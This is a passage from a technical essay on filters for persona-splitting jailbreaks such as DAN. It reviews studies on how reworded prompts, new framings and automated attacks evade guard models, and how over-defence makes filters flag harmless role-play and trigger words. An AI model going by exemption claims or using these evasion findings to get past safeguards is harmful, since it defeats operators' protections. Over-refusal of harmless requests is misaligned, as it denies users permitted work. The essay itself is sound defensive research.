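| Prompt Guard (Chang and colleagues) | 100% of AIM and developer-mode prompts | 43.8% of WildJailbreak | A different set of attacks |
| LlamaGuard (*DecipherGuard*) | 81.6% | 57.5% | Jailbreak techniques added |
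| OpenAI Moderation (*DecipherGuard*) | 76.6% | 39.2% | Jailbreak techniques added |

Prompt Guard's perfect score on AIM and developer mode shows how misleading a test on famous prompts can be. It scored much lower on WildJailbreak, but those prompts also contain different ideas, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has the same problem, because accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 24% on newly written ones that also used new settings.

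*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its detector, Arbiter, caught 96.15% of the WildJailbreak prompts it was tested on, although it was trained on a different dataset. Chang and colleagues may have used a different sample of WildJailbreak, so their figure isn't directly comparable. Still, Arbiter's result is good evidence that varied wording doesn't defeat every detector, so the argument about rewording should be limited to fixed lists and detectors that behave like them.

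### Normalising the text

One response is to convert text to a standard form before applying the rules. Writers can replace letters with digits or with look-alike characters from Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters. A filter can undo these substitutions, for example by turning "R3ply once as Alma" into "reply once as alma", and then match the text as usual.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule-based layer that normalises text quite thoroughly. It standardises Unicode characters, converts look-alike letters to Latin ones, replaces digits used as letters and decodes several common encodings. It then applies 93 patterns, 16 of them for jailbreaks, to four versions of each text: the original, the normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case.

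Keeping the original prompt is sensible because normalising can remove characters that a signature needs to match. If the filter turns every digit into a letter, the signature `\d+ tokens` no longer matches a prompt that gives its character 10 tokens.

Normalising restores disguised spellings but doesn't deal with synonyms or a different sentence structure. Even if a filter reduced "replies" to "reply", the two requests about Alma and Bruno would still share no trigram. In Corll's evaluation, all the detectors compared received cleaned-up text, and the 75 patterns still missed about 86% of attacks.

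### Rewriting the prompt before checking it

A language model can go further by restating each prompt in plain, standard wording before the filter checks it. Ideally, both example requests would become something like "The user wants two answers, labelled Alma and Bruno", and one rule would cover them. Passing the rewritten prompt to the chatbot could also weaken any attacks that depend on their exact wording. Chang and colleagues list this kind of rewriting among existing defences.

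The filter now depends on the model that does the rewriting. If that model leaves out the exemption claim because it seems unimportant, the filter loses its best evidence. The rewriting model also processes the attacker's text, so the prompt could influence it. And if it can restate prompts accurately, an operator might do better to use it directly to check whether the prompt is an attack.

The wording of the instruction given to the rewriting model also matters. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studied encoded attacks on models that accept images, with a guard that checks only a restatement of the input. Rewording the instruction shifted results by as much as 17 percentage points. One version raised the share of attacks blocked from 62.6% to 75.6%, but raised the share of harmless inputs blocked from 55.0% to 78.0%, so the guard blocked harmless inputs slightly more often than attacks. A text filter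 might do better, since plain text is probably easier to restate than an encoded image, but rewriting doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording.

### Training on paraphrases

Developers can also train a detector to give the same result for different wordings of a text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* with six guard models, which are language models that judge whether a text is safe. Before training, small changes in wording could reverse a verdict. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

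The researchers had a language model write several paraphrases of each answer. They then trained each guard model to bring its scores for the whole set closer to a common target. If the guard gives paraphrase *i* a score of *p*ᵢ and the target is *p̂*, the training minimises the average distance

(1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

The mean score can be a poor target. Suppose five versions of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.33 because the one lenient score pulls it up. When a few scores are much higher than the rest, Pinneri and Louizos use a lower target, such as the 25th percentile, which is 0.15 here. In their tests, using the mean made the guards more consistent, partly because they called almost everything safe, and accuracy fell.

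The flip rate is how often at least one paraphrase of an answer reversed the guard's verdict, averaged over three bands of the original safety score. After the training, it fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3, and it also fell for the other five models. The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In those styles, all six models flipped less often on answers they had confidently rated unsafe, but three flipped more often on answers they had confidently rated safe.

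Jailbreak detection may not see the same gains. The guards judged answers, not prompts, and the paraphrases were natural variations that weren't designed to evade a filter. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning, so a different score could be correct. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still allows authorised visitors. In a separate test, the language model that checked the paraphrases was right only 64% of the time when it judged two sentences equivalent, or about 92% when only its most confident judgements were accepted.

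A filter can also become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. The smaller version of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, had the largest relative drop in flip rate, from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy on a standard safety test rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

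## Why new framings go unrecognised

A detector could give every paraphrase of a persona-splitting prompt the same score and still fail to recognise a new framing, because every paraphrase keeps the alter ego and the claim that it is exempt from the rules. A new framing drops or replaces at least one of these, although the forbidden question may be exactly the same.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector recognises persona splitting perfectly, in any wording, but detects nothing else. If 60 of every 100 jailbreaks split a persona, it catches 60% of jailbreaks. If attackers then move to other framings, so that only 20 of every 100 split a persona, it catches 20%. Training it on more paraphrases of persona splitting wouldn't help, because it already recognises them all.

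### Where a paraphrase ends

Two questions settle most cases: whether the prompt still gives the model a second identity, and whether it still claims, in any words, that this identity doesn't have to follow the model's rules. The table applies them to some ways of changing a DAN-style prompt. The last three rows are based on clusters that Shen and colleagues named.

| Change | Alter ego | Exemption claim | Result |
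|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Kept | Kept | Paraphrase |
| The character becomes a mode of the same model | Kept, as a mode | Kept | Paraphrase |
| The whole conversation is exempt ("Exception") | Dropped | Kept, but about the conversation | New framing, though a related one |
| The attack sits inside a fictional world ("Virtualization") | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Either |
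| The model must answer in a narrative style ("Narrative") | Not required | Not required | New framing if both are missing |

Whether a framing is new depends on what a detector has learned. A detector that requires an alter ego would miss the "Exception" prompts, but one that looks for any claim that the model's rules don't apply would catch them as another wording of that claim.

Fictional worlds are harder to classify because a story can imply an exemption without stating it. It is reasonable to call a prompt a paraphrase of the exemption claim if a careful reader would agree that it implies the model's rules don't apply, but not if the story only makes a refusal feel out of place. Detailed characters can also weaken refusals without any exemption claim. The boundary is therefore blurred, though some prompts clearly make the claim and others clearly don't.

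### Prompts outside the large clusters

Jailbreak prompts shared in 2023 suggest how much a detector could miss if it learned only the famous designs. Of Shen and colleagues' 131 clusters, 90.84% held fewer than nine prompts. Yet on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 129 randomly chosen prompts from outside the large clusters had an average attack success rate of 0.644, not far below the 0.685 for the large clusters.

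The large clusters had a bigger lead among the most successful prompts. About 27% of the tested prompts from large clusters succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the others. Even so, that 12% amounts to 16 little-known prompts, of which eight came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit.

The averages include topics such as political lobbying, on which GPT-3.5 usually answered even without a jailbreak. The little-known prompts did about as well as the famous ones on questions that it normally refused. For illegal activity, the success rate was 0.053 without a jailbreak, 0.517 with prompts from the large clusters and 0.530 with the others. For malware, the corresponding rates were 0.087, 0.640 and 0.620.

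This is good evidence that a prompt didn't have to be popular to work, but weaker evidence about new framings, because some of the small clusters could contain reworded versions of famous prompts. The researchers don't report how many of the 129 prompts used an alter ego or an exemption claim.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the known jailbreaks, but three of the little-known prompts still succeeded on it more than 80% of the time. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained its safeguard mainly on the famous prompts.

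### Ordinary roles with unpredictable effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, give reason to doubt that a detector could anticipate new framings by learning which kinds of role make a model easier to jailbreak. They kept the attack the same and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary text not written to affect safety. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that such earlier context puts the model in.

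The first experiments used five personality descriptions, one for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology, such as openness and agreeableness. They covered seven open models, three automated attacks and 50 harmful requests. The descriptions could greatly raise or lower an attack's success rate. Describing Llama-2-7B as conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. Describing Llama-3.1-8B as agreeable cut another's from 54% to 2%.

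In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher success rate than no personality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one extra success in 50 requests adds 2 percentage points, and the highest of five results will often, by chance, exceed a single baseline by that much.

The researchers then tried 15 roles from a public collection of prompts, each of which gave the model a job, such as tutor or engineer. They tested the roles with one attack on two models. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with some of the roles.

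| Role in the system prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Frontend developer | 68% | 6% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

On Llama-2-13B, the change ranged from +50 percentage points for the philosophy tutor to −10 for the performance engineer. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised the rate. Park and colleagues conclude that neither the type of role nor its surface content readily explains the differences. For example, it is doubtful that the philosophy tutor weakens refusals because its prompt encourages open-ended discussion of ethics, since the data analyst's prompt helped the attack far more on the smaller model and slightly hindered it on the larger one.

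The five traits kept the same order when the researchers reworded each personality description ten times for Llama-2-13B and the same attack. Average success rates ranged from 18.4% for agreeableness to 46.8% for openness. So the meaning of a role seems to matter, not just its wording, but its effect depends on the model and the attack, and a filter that reads only the prompt doesn't have that information.

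Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the personality descriptions, so the descriptions weren't jailbreaks by themselves. An input filter might have caught the attack text, which stayed the same throughout. The attack behind the rise from 2% to 58% never succeeded against Llama-2-7B on two other sets of harmful requests, whatever the personality. The researchers scored those two sets with a cruder method that looks for refusal phrases, but in their checks it was much more likely to count a refusal as a success than a success as a refusal. The size of the effect therefore probably depends heavily on the requests.

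### Attack methods left out of training

A more direct test is to train a detector on some attacks and try it on one it has never seen. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, did this with probes. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which attempts worked on five open models. Developer mode was the most successful method on Llama-3.1-8B, where it worked 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the median method. AIM was the most successful on Ministral-8B, where it worked more than 90% of the time.

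The probes used each model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. When the training and test data contained the same methods, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of the training data. On the omitted method, average accuracy for four of the models fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and probe type. Guessing would score about 50%. Ministral's average was 74% to 79%. These averages seem to include one result with nothing left out, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

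Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. They acknowledge that there may also be shared features their probes could not detect.

Park and colleagues trained a similar probe on the personality descriptions and tested it on the 15 job roles, using the same attack. It still worked fairly well, ranking a random successful attempt above a random failed one 89% of the time. This supports the idea that the attack method matters, since changing the role apparently reduced a probe's performance less than changing the attack method did.

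However, Kirch and colleagues' probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, whereas an input filter should flag an attack even if it would have failed. Recognising an attack may be easier than predicting its outcome. Low accuracy could also come from a single misjudgement about a whole method. If a probe predicts that an unfamiliar method will usually succeed and most of the attempts fail, it will be wrong about most of them. The results are therefore more a warning that filters may miss unfamiliar methods than an estimate of how many they would miss.

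### A detector over ten months

Real attackers change their methods gradually, so the speed of change also matters. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

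The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using the current version's labels for that week's prompts instead of new human labels. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, this detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the one they never updated. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt gave the same result.

Self-training depends on jailbreaks changing slowly and on the detector being accurate at the start. A detector can learn a new variant only if it already recognises most examples of it, since otherwise it labels them as harmless and trains on those wrong labels. With one week of initial labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while one retrained on correct labels caught 99.8%, both at a false positive rate of 0.3%. With monthly instead of weekly updates, the self-trained detector's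 recall fell to 95.6%.

The collection probably makes change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks reuse 76 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, with a different harmful request inserted each time. Piet and colleagues had no record of which prompts people used each day, so they simulated users' choices. Half of the simulated users favoured prompts with many votes, and the rest favoured prompts that were gaining votes. A popular prompt could therefore keep appearing for months.

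Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues wanted reusable jailbreaks that work with any question, so they removed 1,036 prompts written for one purpose, many of them long role-play stories. They found 223 of the reusable ones by searching for stock phrases and checking the matches by hand. These choices suit their aim but favour prompts with familiar wording and leave out many of the stories that would probably be hardest to detect. The study also didn't cover conversations that build up to a request over several turns.

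The weekly-retrained detector did badly on truly different attacks, generated by two automated methods that were not in the collection: GCG, which adds a machine-generated string to a request, and AutoDAN. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones, while a separate monitor caught 79% and 51%. The monitor tries the suspicious part of a prompt with other harmful questions and checks what the model answers, so it doesn't need earlier examples of the attack.

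It isn't clear how well this result applies to framings that people invent. A machine-generated string can look nothing like ordinary prose, while a new story is fluent English and may share some features with older jailbreaks.

### Old parts in new combinations

A more optimistic view is that most new attacks recombine old techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, call these techniques "skills" and argue that a defender who knows enough of them can prepare for attacks that don't exist yet.

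They support this with a method called sparse dictionary learning, which describes each item as a mixture of a few entries from a shared list. If *x* is a numerical description of an attack and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the known skills, the method looks for weights such that

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ

with most of the weights equal to zero. An attack is well explained if a handful of skills come close to reproducing its description. Dabas and colleagues report that they could explain unseen attacks in this way, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. A third-party summary of *Adversarial Déjà Vu* gives the scale as about 17,000 skills from 32 research papers, reduced to roughly 400.

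They also trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of complete attacks. According to their abstract, this substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks while keeping unnecessary refusals low.

This view fits many of the prompts people shared in 2023, including "Advanced" and "Virtualization", which combined existing techniques. A detector that can recognise an exemption claim wherever it appears may catch an unfamiliar prompt that includes one.

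But explaining an attack afterwards is easier than recognising it in advance. A larger dictionary will usually fit new attacks better because it offers more entries. There are also about 10.6 million ways to choose three skills from 400. A detector doesn't have to learn every combination if the individual skills reveal the attack, but often they don't. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, for example, a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions were far more effective together than any of them was alone. A filter can't flag every prompt that contains a story or a professional role, so it would have to recognise the combined effect of the parts.

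Dabas and colleagues themselves say that the usual approach of training a model on known attacks often fails against new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* says that defences that push a model's activations towards refusal can also fail on unseen attacks when they depend on a fixed training set. The improvement from training on combinations is therefore the strongest evidence for the optimistic view, because it concerns attacks the model hadn't seen, not just explanations of them.

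### Learning from one example

A defender might not need to anticipate a new framing if one example is enough to learn it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six attack strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar attacks per strategy on other harmful topics, and the researchers trained an input filter on these.

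The best version, a fine-tuned guard model, reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen. At the lower figure, an unseen variant that used to work half the time would work about 3% of the time. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it would refuse about as many prompts as before, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more prompts.

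They also had a language model write regular expressions from the same examples. These cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but lost more of their effect on the variants than the guard model did. This fits the evidence that fixed patterns work poorly when an attack changes.

Each of the variants that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" was a modified form of a strategy the filter had been trained on. For example, one strategy hides requests in a code, and its variant uses a different code. The 93.6% therefore doesn't measure how well the filter would handle the first use of a new framing.

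### How far the numbers disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic results mostly come from tests with different degrees of novelty.

| Detector | What was new to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard (Peng and colleagues) | Variants of strategies it had seen | Attack success down 93.6% |
| Detector with weekly updates (Piet and colleagues) | Each week's reusable jailbreaks | 0.3% missed |
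| Detector without updates (Piet and colleagues) | Reusable jailbreaks up to nine months later | Misses rose to 5.5% |
| Detector with weekly updates (Piet and colleagues) | Two automated attack methods | 10% and 14% caught |
| Probes (Kirch and colleagues) | One attack method at a time | 41% to 64% accuracy on four models, 74% to 79% on the fifth |

The detectors can't be ranked because the measures used to test them differ too much. Still, they did well on modified versions of known attacks and usually much worse on methods that were new to them. If people mostly adapt one another's prompts, a regularly updated detector should catch most of what they write, but an attacker with a very different idea could still get past it.

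New framings for persona jailbreaks probably fall somewhere between those extremes. They reuse characters and stories, which are familiar, but may lack the exemption claim that best separates an attack from ordinary fiction. None of these studies ran the most relevant experiment, which would be to train a detector on persona splitting and test it only on human-written jailbreaks with neither an alter ego nor an exemption claim.

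Learning from examples also requires someone to find the first one. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can identify harmful answers after the model has given them. A company that relied on public websites for examples in 2023 could have waited months. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord, but prompts in the "Anarchy" cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, since the people sharing those prompts had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

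## False alarms on harmless role-play

A filter broadened to catch new wordings and framings may also start flagging harmless users. This is a particular problem with persona splitting, because nearly every part of it has an innocent use. Novelists, text-adventure players and people practising for debates all use some of these parts. A language student might want each reply twice, once from a waiter in Madrid and once from a tutor who corrects the student's Spanish.

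The toy scorer described earlier flags any text with at least 5 points, and its stricter version also requires an exemption claim. The table shows the results of both versions on some harmless texts.

| Harmless text | Signatures found | Total | Toy scorer | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two unnamed speakers | Labels | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Spanish practice with a waiter, who must stay in character, and a tutor | Alter ego, labels, enforcement | 6 | Flags | Passes |
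| Game with an outlaw who "follows no rules" and must stay in character | Alter ego, exemption claim, enforcement | 6 | Flags | Flags |
| News report on DAN and its points system | Alter ego, exemption claim, enforcement | 6 | Flags | Flags |

The stricter version passes the Spanish lesson because the lesson doesn't exempt the waiter from any rules. It flags the outlaw because it can't distinguish the kingdom's rules, which he breaks, from the chatbot's. Flagging the news report is a different kind of mistake, because the rules in the report are the chatbot's.

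### Mention mistaken for use

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Rome is old uses the word "Rome", while someone who says that "Rome" has four letters mentions it. Similarly, the writer of a persona-splitting prompt uses an exemption claim to change the model's behaviour, while a journalist describing the prompt mentions the claim. A filter that matches strings can't distinguish the two, because the words can be identical.

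When a user pastes in an article like Getahun's and asks for a summary, the scorer correctly detects the signatures, so more accurate matching wouldn't prevent the false alarm. The request is harmless because the user isn't asking the model to answer as DAN.

A rule could also require an instruction to answer as the character. That would avoid flagging articles that only describe the prompt, but not one that reproduces it in full, because the article would contain the instruction. Ignoring text inside quotation marks wouldn't work well either, because many articles paraphrase the prompt without quotation marks, and an attacker could put quotation marks around a real jailbreak. The detector has to determine what the user wants done with the text, which may depend on a single sentence before or after a long article.

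### Jailbreaks beside ordinary role-play

Comparing meaning instead of exact words doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms. Shen and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt in their collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then reduced each list from 384 numbers to two so they could plot the prompts on a map. Most jailbreak prompts lay close to regular prompts in an area that their software summarised as "game-player-user-story". The researchers read those regular prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. They concluded that detectors based on meaning would have trouble separating jailbreak prompts from regular ones.

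The map is good evidence that jailbreaks and role-play have similar content, but weaker evidence that a detector can't separate them. Prompts that look close together in two dimensions may be further apart in the original 384 dimensions. One exemption claim in a long description of a game might also barely change a general-purpose embedding. Classifiers trained to find jailbreaks do much better, including Piet and colleagues' detector, which was trained partly on the same collection.

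Asking a model to play a role is very weak evidence of an attack. One source that Shen and colleagues used was a set of 166 prompts for roles such as translator, storyteller and Linux terminal, and only two of them were jailbreaks.

A classifier can also mistake a self-introduction for a request for role-play. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had a classifier label attack prompts by strategy. It gave the role-play label to 20–25% of the prompts, which was too many, because many of them opened with a template in which the writer claimed a job and a hobby. An opening such as "As a nurse who keeps bees" describes the person asking and doesn't tell the model to be a nurse. The researchers noticed the problem when they read the prompts, and revising the classifier's instructions made the labels more accurate. These prompts were attacks, so the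 errors weren't false alarms, but an input filter with the same weakness could flag people for introducing themselves.

### Trigger words in harmless text

Over-defence is a classifier's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures it with a test set called NotInject. The researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in ordinary text, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

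The table shows results for some of the detectors they tested, including their own, InjecGuard.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
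| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught almost every attack, but it also flagged most harmless text, with or without trigger words. Trigger words affected ProtectAI more. Its false positive rate was about three times as high on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain them. It flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, with most of its attention on the word "ignore". Llama Guard 3 had few false alarms, mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

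Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how much trigger words contribute to false alarms by removing them from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three. ProtectAI's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and the rate for Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's detector, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset's rate barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, so something other than the trigger words must explain most of its false alarms. Li and colleagues also say that inserting a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but the sentences in this test contained three.

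The results for Lakera Guard are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that it flagged 58.5% of the three-word sentences, which make up a third of NotInject. In the earlier test it flagged 12.4% of the full set, so it could have flagged at most 37% of those sentences. Lakera Guard is a commercial service and may have changed between the tests, or the two teams may have used different settings.

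The layout of a prompt can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and gave it to Llama 3 models, one of which had extra training with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. On one set of questions, the StruQ model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions often come late in a text, and the StruQ model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came second. A similar bias could lead to refusals of harmless two-part requests, though the study didn't test two-voice role-play.

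More recent guard models still make related mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them and the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. The paper's own guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the whole text, flagged 12%. It flagged nothing in NotInject, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged more prompts as the number of trigger words rose.

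Lek and colleagues also showed several guards a request for credit card details a little at a time. In one version, the card belonged to a fictional character. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdicts, and moving it could reverse them. This illustration used only three versions of one request, but it suggests that a guard can react to a phrase without properly considering the fiction around it.

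None of these figures is a false positive rate for creative writing. NotInject includes prompts about "virtual creations", but its overall score combines them with everyday and technical questions, and its trigger words come from prompt injection, not persona splitting. A more relevant test would use harmless stories, games and articles that contain alter egos and wording similar to exemption claims.

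### When attacks are rare

As the earlier example with 10,000 prompts showed, precision depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a filter has 90% recall. The table shows what happens to 100,000 prompts.

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
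|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | about 100 of 99,900 | 47% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from about 8% to 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, because harmless prompts outnumber attacks 999 to 1.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, because the share of attacks in real traffic varies and may be hard to measure. Research collections can be very misleading about that share. About 9% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered were jailbreaks, and at that rate the filter with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 90%.

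InjecGuard's 14.3% false positive rate on other harmless texts would be a serious problem in live use. With 77.4% recall and 1 attack in 1,000 prompts, only about 0.5% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The test texts may be harder than ordinary prompts, so this share could be higher in practice. Piet and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 0.1% on the harmless prompts in their collection, which shows that a low rate is possible, at least when a detector is trained and tested on similar material.

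An average false positive rate can also hide who gets flagged. Suppose a fifth of harmless prompts involve role-play, and the filter flags 5% of those and no others. The overall rate is 1%, but role-players get all the false alarms. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a novelist who sends 50 prompts in an afternoon has a 92% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). In practice, prompts in one story resemble each other, so one novelist might get no flags and another dozens.

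### The cost of a wider rule

Suppose an operator's rule matches only a few famous phrases. It catches 30% of attacks and flags 0.01% of harmless prompts. The operator then widens it to match any character said to have no rules, and it now catches 60% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows the effect on a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
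|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 300 | about 100 | 75% |
| Wide | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |

Catching each additional attack produces about 33 more false alarms. This figure is invented, but the pattern is probably common, because the easiest attacks to catch use phrases that hardly anyone else writes, and the remaining paraphrases look more like ordinary fiction.

Trained classifiers can have the same trade-off. When Li and Liu added attack examples in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to InjecGuard's training data, the share of attacks it caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%. But the share of harmless NotInject sentences it flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%.

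The researchers then improved both. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added. The retrained detector caught 77.4% of attacks and flagged only 12.7% of NotInject. An existing method for reducing such biases lowered false alarms by nearly as much, but the detector then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

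The improvement on NotInject may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the new training texts, apparently from the same instructions. But false alarms also fell on other harmless texts, from 18.6% to 14.3%. A similar approach for persona-splitting filters would add plenty of harmless role-play and writing about jailbreaks to the training data.

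### What a flag should trigger

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the operator does with it. If the operator blocks every flagged prompt, a false alarm costs the user an answer. Let *p* be the filter's precision, *C*ₐ the cost of letting an attack through and *C*ₕ the cost of blocking a harmless prompt. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

*p* · *C*ₐ > (1 − *p*) · *C*ₕ

If a filter has 8% precision, blocking the prompts it flags is worthwhile only if letting an attack through is at least 11 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt. At 47% precision, letting an attack through only has to be slightly worse.

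*C*ₐ also depends on the model behind the filter, because the model may refuse an attack that gets through. Standard jailbreaks succeeded against OpenAI's 2025 models at most 4% of the time. At that rate, blocking the 90 attacks in the 100,000-prompt example would prevent about four forbidden answers, but the filter would also block 999 harmless prompts. This could still be worthwhile if the chatbot might reveal something catastrophic, but hardly if the worst it might do is write a rude poem. The calculation would change for a weaker model or a new attack.

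When a filter blocks a DAN prompt, the user gets no answer even to a harmless question inside it, much as GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 + 1 in November 2023. Blocking such a prompt is a false alarm if the operator wants to stop only harmful requests, but not if the operator wants to stop persona splitting itself.

The operator can send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate detector instead of blocking them. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, only 1,089 of the 100,000 prompts would need this second check. Suppose the second detector confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless prompts. It would confirm about 86 attacks and 20 harmless prompts, which raises precision to 81%. A false alarm from the first filter then usually causes the user only a short delay, so the operator can use a wider rule there. A wider rule may also be necessary to keep recall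 high, because attacks that the first filter misses never reach the second detector.

The 2% may be too low, because the first detector has already wrongly flagged every harmless prompt that reaches the second. If both react to the same trigger words and the second wrongly confirms 30% of these prompts, precision is only 22%. The second detector should use different evidence where possible, such as the model's answer.

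Logging is the mildest response because the user still gets an answer. An analyst can review the prompt later, as with Splunk's hourly rule for Copilot. A false alarm wastes the analyst's time and reduces the user's privacy, since the analyst may read their unfinished novel. Logging doesn't stop an attack, but it can help the operator find new attack prompts and correct bad rules. Attackers also don't learn that the filter has recognised their prompt, as they would from a block, so they have less reason to reword it.

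Operators can also use logs to find accounts with repeated flags, which could reveal someone testing one jailbreak after another. But a novelist whose story keeps triggering the same rule will also collect flags quickly. An analyst should read some of the prompts before suspending an account, because twenty flags caused by the same fictional outlaw are not much stronger evidence of a jailbreak attempt than a single flag.

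## Detectors that do not depend on fixed wording

Manner detectors try to recognise a jailbreak technique, such as persona splitting, while content detectors check the user's request or the model's answer for harmful content. The table shows how each type would ideally treat four prompts.

| Prompt | Manner detector | Content detector |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question about how to make a nerve agent | Passes | Flags |
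| The same question put to DAN | Flags | Flags |
| DAN asked to add 1 + 1 | Flags | Passes |
| A story about an outlaw who obeys no king | Passes | Passes |

The two kinds of detector look for different things, but developers can build either kind with embeddings, trained classifiers, language models or probes. None of these methods needs a list of fixed phrases, but wording can still affect the results of all of them.

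### Similarity to known attacks

An embedding detector converts each prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known attacks. If *u* is the new prompt's embedding and *v* is a stored one, the usual measure is the cosine between them:

similarity = ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

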